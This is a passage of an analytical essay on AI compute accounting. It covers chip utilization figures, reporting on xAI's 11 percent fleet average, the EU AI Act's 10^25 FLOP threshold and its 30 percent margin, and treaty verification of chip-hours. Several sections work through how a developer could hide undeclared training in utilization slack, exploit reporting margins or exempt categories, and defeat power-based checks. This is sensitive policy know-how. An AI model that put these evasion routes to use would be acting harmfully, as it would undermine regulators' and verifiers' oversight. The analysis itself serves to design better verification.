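Baker and colleagues write that an AI chip's utilization can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. The range covers AI workloads in general, across different types of work, hardware and software, and they don't tie either figure to a particular workload. Generating one text at a time easily explains the low figure, but none of the training runs described so far comes near 90 percent.

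The usual utilization range for pretraining, 20 to 60 percent, spans a factor of three, while Baker and colleagues' range spans a factor of at least 90. For generation alone, a reasonable range is 1 to 30 percent, a factor of 30. The lower figure fits a mixture-of-experts model with a modest batch, and the upper figure is the planning assumption for an H100. A verifier who knew only the chip-hours and the model's size could conclude very little.

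Knowing how the chips were divided narrows the estimate considerably. With Microsoft's split, a learner running at 10 to 20 percent utilization, and one to four tokens processed for each token trained on, utilization across the whole job would be between 2 and 7 percent. The high end is three or four times the low end, a spread similar to that in pretraining but at a much lower level. But the developer supplies the number of tokens processed per token trained on, and only logs of discarded rollouts and cache use can support that figure.

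Low utilization in reinforcement learning also limits what a developer could do with chip-hours saved in pretraining. Microsoft would have saved 380,000 chip-hours by running MAI-Base-1 at 22 percent utilization. Those chip-hours would yield about 7 × 10^23 FLOP if used for more pretraining at 20 percent, but only a fifth to a little over a third of that in a reinforcement-learning job at 4.2 to 7.4 percent, because most of the chips would spend their time reading parameters and caches from memory.

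Beam's reinforcement learning took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, or about 7 million chip-hours. It produced over 100 million rollouts, about 14 per chip-hour. At that rate, the 380,000 chip-hours would produce 5.4 million rollouts, enough for 128 attempts at each of 42,000 tasks but only about 5 percent of Beam's total. Small inefficiencies in pretraining could therefore hide a focused reinforcement learning project, but not one on Beam's scale, which would take more than twice as many chip-hours as Beam's entire pretraining run.

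## xAI's reported 11 percent across a whole fleet

The utilization figures from Meta and Microsoft each describe a single training run. In spring 2026, journalists reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, ran its entire fleet of roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips at an MFU of about 11 percent. A verifier checking everything a developer does would need company-wide figures like this, but the reporting on xAI omits most of the information needed to use this one.

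### The memo and its retellings

Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* first reported the memo. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become president of xAI, told staff that the training performance of xAI's computing was "embarrassingly low" and that the company planned to improve it significantly within two months. SpaceX had acquired xAI in February. The memo probably dates from April 2026, since the article looks back on events in March and a summary of the follow-up reporting was online by 1 May.

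The 11 percent comes from Stephanie Palazzolo at The Information, who cites a person who saw the data in an internal memo and dates the figure only to "recent weeks". Business Insider gave no percentage. A researcher at a rival company told Palazzolo that 11 percent was appallingly low, but also that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40 percent.

The story changed as others repeated it. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short online summary, gave 40 percent as the typical figure at other labs, rather than a level most competitors struggle to pass. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, took the 11 percent to mean that only about 60,000 chips were in use. MFU doesn't measure how many chips are in use, and every chip could have been busy at 11 percent of its peak speed.

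Mujtaba also compares xAI with Meta at 43 percent and Google at 46 percent, and the headline presents these as figures for their fleets. But Meta reported the 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B in its fastest configuration, on 8,192 chips, and the Google figure appears to be the 46.2 percent reported for PaLM in 2022. Each figure describes a single model in steady running. The same article mentions an xAI target of 50 percent, with no date and no clear source.

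### What the 11 percent might measure

Even the number of chips is uncertain. The Information reports around 500,000 and Mujtaba 550,000, all of them H100s and H200s. That mix can't be quite right, because SemiAnalysis had already counted about 30,000 GB200s alongside some 200,000 H100s and H200s in xAI's first large cluster in 2025. The GB200s were 13 percent of those chips but provided about 27 percent of the cluster's 16-bit peak, so a single peak speed doesn't apply to every chip in a mixed fleet.

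The number format matters as much here as it did for Microsoft, and nobody has reported which peak xAI divided by. If it was the 8-bit peak, xAI's result would be ordinary, since the comparable figure for MAI-Base-1 is 10 percent. Even against the 16-bit peak, utilization for Arcee's Trinity Large was only 10 to 12 percent over its whole run.

It is also unclear whether the 11 percent is an average over every chip xAI owned, including idle ones, or only over chips that were training a model. Palazzolo attributes low utilization mainly to idle time, because training is "bursty": researchers use many chips at once, then fewer while they study the results and decide what to try next.

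Other evidence points to slow training jobs. The site gentic.news, relaying SemiAnalysis, reports that xAI's training software ran at under 10 percent MFU and that the company has abandoned it. The software used Google's JAX programming library, and Nvidia's JAX engineers had given xAI priority for two years without fixing the problem. Musk has since announced a replacement written in C for 220,000 GB300 chips and claimed it could make large training runs more than ten times as fast.

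Costello (2026), in *xAI and 10X Training*, argues from this claim that the old software must have run at less than 8 percent of peak, because even the best software reaches only about 80 percent. The inference is weak because Musk was describing a potential gain, part of which could come from a number format with fewer bits rather than from better software. Costello's company, Ceramic, also sells competing software. Still, Nicolls was complaining specifically about training performance, so slow jobs were probably a large part of the problem.

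A verifier needs to know whether the 11 percent covers the whole fleet or only active training jobs. If it described only active training jobs, and those jobs occupied 70 percent of the chip-hours while the rest sat idle, the average for the whole fleet would be below 8 percent. Idle chips are also easier to check than slow ones, because a verifier can identify chips with no job from a scheduler's records, but can't tell from them whether a job ran slowly because of bad software or because it was sharing its chips with something else.

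### Why a fleet runs below its best run

A developer tunes a large final run for weeks and then tries to keep it going without a break, but most of its other work gets less attention. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) note that research work tends to use chips less fully than final runs because of waiting between experiments, failed jobs, debugging and other idle periods. Lablup's logs record many failed launches even on a cluster devoted to one model.

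Research also takes up most of the budget. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at 12.3 and 22.6 percent, using disclosures from the companies' stock-market listings. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher, since they get more FLOP from each chip-hour.

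Running finished models for users can also lower a fleet's MFU, even when no chip is idle. Palazzolo notes that developers can do this work more steadily and predictably than they can train new models. That keeps the chips occupied, but generating text uses them inefficiently.

The hypothetical fleet below shows how these effects combine. Its large pretraining run reaches 35 percent, the top of the 15 to 35 percent range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. They are less sure about reinforcement learning, for which they give 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

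| Use of the chips | Share of chip-hours | MFU | Contribution to the fleet's MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large pretraining run | 20% | 35% | 7 points |
| Reinforcement learning and serving users | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Experiments | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| Idle time, debugging and failed launches | 30% | 0% | none |
| Whole fleet | 100% | | 11% |

A fleet average of 11 percent is therefore compatible with a main pretraining run whose utilization few competitors could beat. Raising that run's utilization from 35 to 40 percent would lift the fleet average only from 11 to 12 percent. Giving the run half of the fleet's idle hours would lift the average to about 16 percent without any software changes.

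### A month of 500,000 chips

A company with 500,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly the 16-bit speed of an H100), could do at most 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 30 days. If all the chips count towards its MFU for that period, they would do 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 11 percent and 5.2 × 10^26 at 40 percent. The difference, 3.8 × 10^26, is nearly 40 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the most capable AI models.

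The true figures for xAI could be quite different. If 220,000 of the 500,000 chips were GB300s, every total would rise by more than half. An MFU of 40 percent is unrealistic for a whole fleet, because every chip would have to match the better pretraining runs at all hours, with no failed experiments and no text generation. The table therefore also applies the slack formula to lower values, including the reported MFU of 11 percent.

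| Attainable MFU for the fleet | Chip-hours freed, out of 360 million | Further FLOP that fit | Equivalent runs of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 96 million | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 162 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 261 million | 3.8 × 10^26 | 9.3 |

Nothing in the reporting suggests that xAI was hiding any work. But if a verifier had accepted 11 percent utilization from a developer that could have reached 15 percent, the developer could have used the difference to train, within a month, an undeclared model that took as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

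Small errors in MFU matter more on a larger fleet. On 500,000 chips, one percentage point of MFU amounts to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a month, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. On 2,048 of the same chips, it amounts to 5 × 10^22, about half a percent of the threshold. A verifier therefore needs more precise estimates of efficiency for the largest developers than for a start-up.

The verifier also can't apply the utilization of a single run to a whole fleet. If it applied Llama's 41 percent to a fleet that really averaged 11 percent, it would expect almost four times as much work as the developer could show, and might accuse the developer of hiding the rest. The opposite mistake, applying a fleet average to a single run, is more useful to a developer that wants to cheat. At 11 percent, the recipe for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 104 million H100-hours, but Meta's model card lists 30.84 million.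 A developer that got a verifier to accept its fleet average for a run this efficient could hide more than 70 million chip-hours.

A fleet also runs far more work than its published recipes cover. Ceramic estimates that three significant Llama models released after July 2024 account for about 11 million H100-hours, or 3 percent of what Meta's training clusters could have supplied in the rest of that year. The estimate is rough, Ceramic has a product to sell, and the period starts just after the 405B run, which alone used nearly three times as many hours. But even if the share were the 10 to 23 percent that Denain and Wu found, a verifier with every released model's recipe would still have to account for most of the research budget. Thousands of small experiments make up much of the remainder, and a developer may not have kept a tidy record of each one.

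### The price of an idle chip

Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for H800s. At those prices, raising the example fleet's utilization from 11 to 20 percent would save 162 million chip-hours a month, worth about $240 million to $490 million.

Newer capacity costs more. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11.60 per chip-hour, according to *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026). *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a lower figure from *The New York Times* of roughly $800 million, which would still be about $10 per chip-hour. If a tenth of those chips stood idle, Google would lose $80 million to $92 million a month. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has told SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" is a firing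 offense.

Developers already measure their own utilization, as the xAI memo shows, so a verifier would have good reason to doubt a large developer that claimed to have no such records. A developer that reports very low utilization for many months would also need a good explanation. When a chip-hour can be rented out for $10, an honest developer would have fixed the problem or leased the chips to someone else.

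The pressure doesn't always work quickly, though. xAI's software was still slow after two years of expert help from Nvidia. The pressure also doesn't always favour a high MFU. In Faisal's account, Musk told staff that the money each chip earns matters most, and a chip serving paying customers at 3 percent MFU may well earn more than one training a model at 40 percent.

Renting out chips also complicates the count. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how xAI agreed in May to supply a large amount of capacity to Anthropic, and soon after made a deal with Google. Some of the chips at xAI's sites were then running other developers' work. A verifier who multiplied the chips on site by xAI's own MFU would credit xAI with its tenants' computing, and could miss that computing when checking Anthropic or Google. The April figure of 11 percent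 also wouldn't show how efficiently the tenants ran their jobs.

Pressure to raise MFU can also make the figure less reliable. Costello warns that engineers can raise it by training on more text per step, which keeps the chips busier but, beyond a certain point, adds little to what the model learns. The online summary of The Information's story says some xAI teams reportedly reran completed tests to make their usage look better. The repeated operations would raise the fleet's MFU if xAI counted them as useful work, and hardware counters would record them as real activity, but they would not match any training recipe that xAI could declare.

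## How EU rules treat uncertainty about efficiency

Under the EU's AI Act, a company's estimate of its own training compute determines which rules apply to its model. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must then evaluate the model, limit its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since a provider may calculate the total from its chips, the utilization it assumes can put the model above or below the threshold.

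### What a provider has to report

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that providers should make an estimate before the main pretraining run starts, because providers have to allocate the chips in advance. The notification should give the total to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it. In the guidelines, the Commission doesn't specifically ask for chip-hours or MFU.

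A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify anyone, although it should keep monitoring its total. It records the estimate in technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request. According to Annex XI on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the documentation covers the computing used, the training time and the energy consumed. But providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. If the developer of an open model estimates its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, there may therefore be no documented figure.

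The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

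The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the compute threshold, the notification duty and Annex XI unchanged. It lets the AI Office enter business premises in the EU and examine records when supervising certain AI systems, such as products that a developer builds on its own model. It is unclear whether the AI Office could use this power to check a training-compute figure. Even if it could, the power would often be of little help, because about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, according to an estimate by Erben and colleagues.

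### Two formulas and a 30 percent margin

The European Commission lets providers choose either of two methods for estimating compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, peak FLOP/s and the average utilization over the whole period (U). For large dense models, the architecture-based method gives the usual 6 × parameters × tokens. The estimate must be, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and the provider should document its assumptions and uncertainties.

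U includes time lost to failures, so for MAI-Base-1 it would be 18 percent, not the 20 percent of normal running. The guidelines call U "GPU utilisation" without defining the term, but they exclude recomputation from the total, so U has to mean MFU. A provider that mistakenly used HFU for a run with full recomputation would report a total one third too high. The error would still be within the margin, because the true total would be 75 percent of the reported one.

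If a provider knows how many chips it used, for how many hours, and their peak speed, the whole error margin is available for uncertainty about utilization. An estimate that assumes 30 percent utilization is accurate enough if the true figure is between 21 and 39 percent. No single assumed value can cover the usual range of 20 to 60 percent, so a provider has to know its own utilization more precisely than that range.

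Two of the guidelines' eight examples fall short of this standard because they assume 50 percent utilization, which is within the margin only if the true figure was between 35 and 65 percent. Llama 3.1 405B would fall just inside that range, at about 37 percent over the whole run. MAI-Base-1, Beam and Trinity Large were all below 20 percent.

One of these two examples is a language model with a billion parameters that used 370,000 H100-hours. At 50 percent utilization, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model of this size would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, but no other model on the list used more than 36 trillion. If this model used 36 trillion, its utilization was about 16 percent and the Commission's total is three times too high. The error makes little difference here, because the model would still exceed 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the guidelines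 generally treat a language model as general-purpose. Near the systemic-risk threshold, an error of this size could change a model's classification.

### What the Joint Research Centre study would add

In a study that doesn't represent the Commission's position, Erben and colleagues ask providers for both estimates. They prefer the hardware-based one for regulation because it is simple, works for any training method and reveals less about the model's design and data. However, a hardware total can't show which activity the operations went to.

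Erben and colleagues would also have providers state in the notification the expected MFU for each phase of training, along with the type and number of chips, the number format, the estimated failure rate, and the shortest and longest planned durations. A forecast is useful because the provider has to commit to it before knowing how many chip-hours it will need to explain. If a provider forecast 20 percent and later reported 12, the AI Office would have an obvious reason to ask why. A provider that planned to hide computation could forecast a low MFU from the start, but it would then have to reconcile that figure with the smaller test runs behind the forecast.

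Erben and colleagues' advice on number formats is less convincing. They recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format when two jobs share a chip, such as 16-bit training and 8-bit text generation, because monitoring tools can't separate the jobs. They accept that this may overestimate the total.

The overestimate arises because the formula then credits every hour with the 8-bit peak, even the hours that the chip spent on 16-bit work at half that peak. MAI-Base-1 was a single job, but it mixed the two formats and so gives an idea of the error:

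| Peak used for MAI-Base-1 | Utilization used | Estimated pretraining total |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 18%, measured against the 16-bit peak | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 18%, measured against the 16-bit peak | 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 9%, measured against the 8-bit peak | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

In the middle row, the pretraining run would exceed the threshold only because the peak and the utilization don't match. The last row shows that using the smallest format causes no error if the provider recalculates utilization against the same peak. But the provider would have to know how many useful operations the chips did, so it wouldn't need the formula.

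An annex to the study recommends combining the two estimates using their harmonic mean, which is always closer to the smaller estimate and always less than twice its value. With a recipe estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and a hardware estimate of 5 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.1 × 10^24, just under the threshold. A provider that kept its recipe estimate at or below 5 × 10^24 could never cross the threshold by this measure, however high its hardware estimate was. It would be safer to use the larger estimate until the provider explains the difference.

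### What a declaration of 9 × 10^24 could conceal

Suppose a provider declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 10 percent below the threshold. Erben and colleagues note that the two estimation methods typically agree to within a factor of 2, and suggest that a mismatch of more than a factor of 10 between the provider's estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. The table uses each of these factors, and the Commission's margin, as a limit on how far the true total could exceed the declared one.

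| Tolerance | Highest total that fits | Computing beyond the declaration | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's 30 percent | 1.17 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 7% of a run |
| Factor of 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 22% of a run |
| Factor of 10 | 9 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 | two runs |

Every total in the second column is above 10^25, so none of the three tolerances is tight enough to show that the model is below the threshold. That would take a margin of about 11 percent or less. Under the Commission's margin, any declaration between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could be for a model that is above the threshold.

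The Commission's wording leaves some room for abuse. A provider that knew its total was 1.15 × 10^25 could report 9.0 × 10^24 and argue that the figure was accurate to within 30 percent. The guidelines allow the margin because precise estimates are difficult to get, so the AI Office could fairly reply that this provider had no such difficulty. A simpler rule would require the provider's central estimate, with the margin stated separately.

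The 10-times yardstick is too loose to catch much cheating. Erben and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10, and honest mistakes can easily exceed it. A provider that used total instead of active parameters would overstate the recipe count by a factor of 21 for Beam and 28 for MAI-Base-1. A provider that wanted to deceive the AI Office could easily make its two estimates match by calculating its MFU from the recipe. The study concedes that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect fraud.

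A difference of 2 to 10 times between two estimates is large enough to need an explanation but too small, by the study's standard, to count as evidence of non-compliance. The study suggests that regulators could ask for a more detailed justification of each estimate, and a factor of 2 would be a sensible threshold for doing so. But the AI Office would first need a second estimate, and the Commission's guidelines require only one.

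Erben and colleagues suggest checking a provider's declaration by inferring chip-hours from the electricity that the training run consumed. But Annex XI allows a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption to base the figure on the computing used, and a figure calculated that way adds no information. For an independent check, the AI Office would need a meter reading or an electricity bill.

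### How tight the margin should be

One argument for a generous margin is that utilization varies even among honestly reported runs. Microsoft's MFU ranged from 16 to 22 percent on one type of chip, and a provider that has to estimate its total before training starts can't know how often its machines will fail. Another argument is that checking every estimate closely would take a lot of work. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007. They also consider it impractical to collect logs from every chip in the largest clusters.

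The threshold is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a provider above it can argue that its model doesn't. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. They estimate that the training compute of notable models grows four- to five-fold a year. At 4.5-fold, an error of 30 percent equals about two months of growth, which is tolerable for sorting models into categories. An error of a factor of 2 equals five and a half months, and a factor of 10 equals a year and a half.

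Providers know their own efficiency far better than outsiders do. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to carefully track its computing and the efficiency it achieves, because the chips cost so much. The published cases support this. Beam's two estimates agree to within 9 percent, and for Llama 3.1 405B, different ways of counting attention change the total by about 7 percent in either direction.

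A tight margin is therefore much easier to justify after a run than before it. Thirty percent is reasonable for a forecast, but a provider with ordinary logs from a completed pretraining run should be able to estimate its compute to within 10 percent. Reinforcement learning may need a wider margin, at least until providers routinely log the tokens their chips generate and process.

Even a very tight margin would do little to limit slack, because it applies to the model's FLOP and not to the provider's chip-hours. A provider could report a model's FLOP to within 1 percent and still have used a third of the hours for something else, by stating an MFU low enough to make the training run appear to fill them all. The Act covers the compute used for a model but does not require providers to account for all their chip-hours.

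### What goes into the total

The choice of what to count can change the total by more than any of these margins. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a developer should count all the computing it uses to develop a model, because it could shift work into any exempt category to avoid counting it. The Commission's guidelines, published later, contain several of the exemptions they warned about.

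| Type of computing | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Counted |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Excluded | Counted |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from | Excluded | Counted |
| Generating training data that isn't public | Counted, including discarded samples | Counted |
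| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Excluded | Excluded |

Counting recomputation could put the provider that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP over the threshold, since with full recomputation its chips would have executed 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's rule of excluding recomputation is still better for applying the threshold, because repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make a model more capable. An account of chip time, however, needs to include the repeated operations.

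Experiments could have a far larger effect. Denain and Wu found a share of 10 to 23 percent for final training runs. If the 9 × 10^24 FLOP were that share of all the computing behind the model, the full total would be between 4 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is only a rough illustration, since their shares cover whole companies and measure spending instead of operations. But a provider can leave most of its computing out of the declared total without misstating anything.

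In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues would exempt even more. They would leave out the generation of reusable training data, partly because auditors would struggle to tell which model had produced it. The Commission counts the compute used to generate such data unless the data is publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

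By the same logic, rejected rollouts in reinforcement learning should count too, so the legal total would include the compute whose efficiency is hardest to predict. MAI-Base-1's pretraining and its later training on longer texts used about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving about 2.5 × 10^24 before the 10^25 threshold. Using that remainder on the 4,864 chips of Microsoft's largest reinforcement-learning job would take 32 days at 7.4 percent utilization and 57 days at 4.2 percent. An outsider who knew only that utilization range could not predict to within three weeks when the model would cross the threshold, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

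Casper and colleagues accept that some figures will be estimates, and suggest that regulators publish the error margins they will tolerate. In return, developers would have to file itemised reports that auditors can check, and justify every estimate and exemption. Such a report would be more useful than a single total with a tighter margin, because the AI Office could ask for evidence on the items that are hardest to estimate, such as discarded rollouts.

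They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, partly to guard against errors or fraud in the compute figure. A developer pays the same for a chip-hour however much computing the chip does, so this threshold wouldn't depend on utilization. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million hours would have cost $46 million to $93 million, whether the chips ran at 20 or 40 percent of peak.

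## How a treaty verifier could match chip-hours to declared work

A verifier of a treaty between rival states would have to account for all the chip-hours at known data centres, which EU rules don't require. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of doing this with sensors outside the chips. In each, the verifier estimates how much the chips were used, works out how much of that use the declared work explains, and judges whether the rest could hide a violation.

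| Option | Total to explain | Part that the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient running | Active chip-hours | Declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × assumed MFU) |
| B: estimate the operations | Hardware FLOP, estimated from power and other readings | Declared model FLOP × allowed ratio of HFU to MFU |
| C: check physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power draw or data traffic fits a declared job |

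All three depend on knowing that the declared work happened. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe one way to check. The developer keeps a record of the run, including its data, settings and saved copies of the model, and the verifier repeats short segments in a data centre that both sides trust. They estimate that this method would take one to five years to develop. It would also expose code and models that a state may count among its most sensitive secrets.

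### Option A: assume the chips ran efficiently

Chip-hours are fairly easy to count. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on each server's power supply and protecting them with cameras and tamper-evident seals. Peak speed is harder to verify if the verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer, which may be in the same country as the developer. The verifier could compare the chips with reference chips, or take one of the developer's chips apart layer by layer and scan it.

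Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. If the verifier assumes an MFU of 50 percent, the declared work explains

10^25 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 5.6 million chip-hours

An honest developer that averaged 40 percent MFU used 6.9 million chip-hours, 20 percent of them unexplained. One that averaged 20 percent used 13.9 million, 60 percent of them unexplained. The unexplained share is 1 − u/v, as in the slack formula, and u is still the developer's MFU. Here, though, v is the MFU the verifier assumed instead of the MFU the developer could have reached.

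The unexplained hours are a serious problem for both the verifier and the developer. At 50 percent MFU, the 8.3 million unexplained hours in the second case could hold another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, more than the developer declared. The verifier cannot tell from the totals whether the developer trained one model slowly or trained two.

A lower assumption would clear more honest developers, but it would also give free hours to any developer that runs faster than the verifier assumed:

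| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Unexplained if honest at 40% | Unexplained if honest at 20% | Hours a developer running at 50% could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.9 million | none | none | 8.3 million |
| 30% | 9.3 million | none | 33% | 3.7 million |
| 40% | 6.9 million | none | 50% | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 20% | 60% | none |
| 60% | 4.6 million | 33% | 67% | none |

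Baker and colleagues favour assuming high utilization, so that a developer can't gain hidden computing by exceeding the assumed figure. They recognise that honest developers may then fail the check, and the published runs suggest that nearly all would. At an assumed 50 percent, the simple recipe count would leave 31 percent of Llama 3.1 405B's hours unexplained, and 66 to 80 percent for MAI-Base-1, Beam and Trinity Large. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, report an average MFU of 25 percent across 608 training jobs run by a research group at Nvidia, which makes the chips. The same 50 percent assumption would leave half the hours of an average job there unexplained.

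The definition of an active hour could shift these figures somewhat. After a crash, the chips draw much less power, so a verifier could leave that time out of the total. But it couldn't easily leave out time when the chips ran slowly, which was the largest category of lost time in Microsoft's accounts.

### What it would cost to set the assumption fairly

Baker and colleagues first propose replacing the deliberately high assumption with an estimate of the best MFU that the workload and cluster could reach. The simplest way to make this estimate is to use records of similar runs. Developers would have to give up some secrecy, because the most useful records are private. "Similar" also has to be defined narrowly. Meta's 41 percent, for instance, would have been a poor estimate of Microsoft's 20 percent.

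The verifier could also model the workload to predict utilization, as Amazon's MFU predictor does with an average error below 15 percent. Suppose the developer in the example reached 40 percent, the most it could. A prediction 15 percent too high, at 46 percent, would leave 13 percent of its hours unexplained, while one 15 percent too low, at 34 percent, would give it 1.2 million hours to spare. That is much better than a flat 50 percent for everyone, but the spare hours are still nearly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. The verifier would also need details of the model and cluster, which a developer might not want to disclose.

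A verifier could also time the developer's own code. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to submit a version that runs at its original speed, alongside one that is easier to inspect. Timing it would show how fast the submitted code runs, but not whether better code could run faster. It would also miss much of the delay in a large run, because the trusted cluster would be small, and a few dozen chips can't reproduce the communication among 16,384.

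Any such estimate goes out of date when a developer finds a faster method. Baker and colleagues propose using option C to watch for this, since a software change might also change the chips' physical signature.

The second remedy is to help the developer reach the assumed MFU, which the developer could pay for out of its savings. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this is technology transfer, with political drawbacks as well as benefits, but they argue that the gains are limited because training commonly reaches about 50 percent already. That figure looks too optimistic for mixture-of-experts models. Raising a developer from 20 to 50 percent would let it do two and a half times as much training on the same chips, and few states would want to give a rival that advantage.

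The help might also fail, as Nvidia's did at xAI. Microsoft gave up speed for exact reproducibility, which could help the verifier, but a treaty that penalised low MFU would discourage developers from doing the same.

### Option B: estimate the operations

Under option B, running slowly does not hurt an honest developer, because the verifier estimates how many operations the chips executed, and a chip executes none while it waits for data. Recomputation is the difficulty, because it makes the chips execute more operations than the recipe requires.

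Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. If the verifier makes no allowance for recomputation, a third of the executed operations are unexplained. If the verifier accepts up to 1.5 executed FLOP per declared FLOP, this developer passes, but another developer that declared the same amount and recomputed nothing could hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP of other training.

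A ratio of 1.5 is high even for full recomputation, which normally gives 4/3. If the verifier accepted ratios only up to 4/3, the developer in the example would have to explain the remaining 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 percent of what its chips executed.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty set a maximum ratio for developers. The strictest version would ban recomputation, which they say would make training substantially less efficient. A milder limit might have little effect on efficiency, since the partial recomputation that Korthikanti and colleagues used added 1 or 2 percent to the operations. But Reflection needed full recomputation for Beam's reinforcement learning on long texts, so it would be hard to set a single limit for all training.

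Option B is easier to apply to running a finished model, which normally involves no recomputation. Applying it to reinforcement learning is harder, because the chips may process the same history again each time the model's parameters change.

A verifier can't combine the strictest forms of options A and B for the same training run. Option A assumes the developer did whatever maximised MFU, which may include recomputation, but the strict form of option B allows no recomputation.

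### Why power does not map simply onto operations

To estimate operations from electricity, the verifier multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per joule. Baker and colleagues explain why operations per joule vary. Chips spend energy on moving data as well as on arithmetic, and they leak some even when idle. Arithmetic with more bits takes more energy. Raising the clock speed increases power faster than it increases operations, and the highest usable clock speed depends on the cooling.

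One energy reading may therefore fit several workloads, such as a certain amount of training or a different amount of text generation. The developer would have to show the results of one of these workloads. This still leaves a gap if servers differ, because the developer could claim that each server did the job it was worst at. To address this, Baker and colleagues would require the claimed assignment of jobs to be roughly efficient overall.

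Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much uncertainty this creates on Nvidia's A100. Among the operations they tested, energy use varied by a factor of 25, from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one on 8-bit integers to 19.5 for one in a 32-bit format. Within a single 16-bit format, it still varied by a factor of two, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of which numbers the chip was multiplying. An idle chip drew 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

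They then calculated the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. Two limits apply, and the smaller one counts:

- energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP / (r_hidden × peak)
- time limit = (1 − h) × s

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between r_low and r_high energy per operation, and hidden work uses at least r_hidden. ΔP is the uncertainty in background power, and s is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared format.

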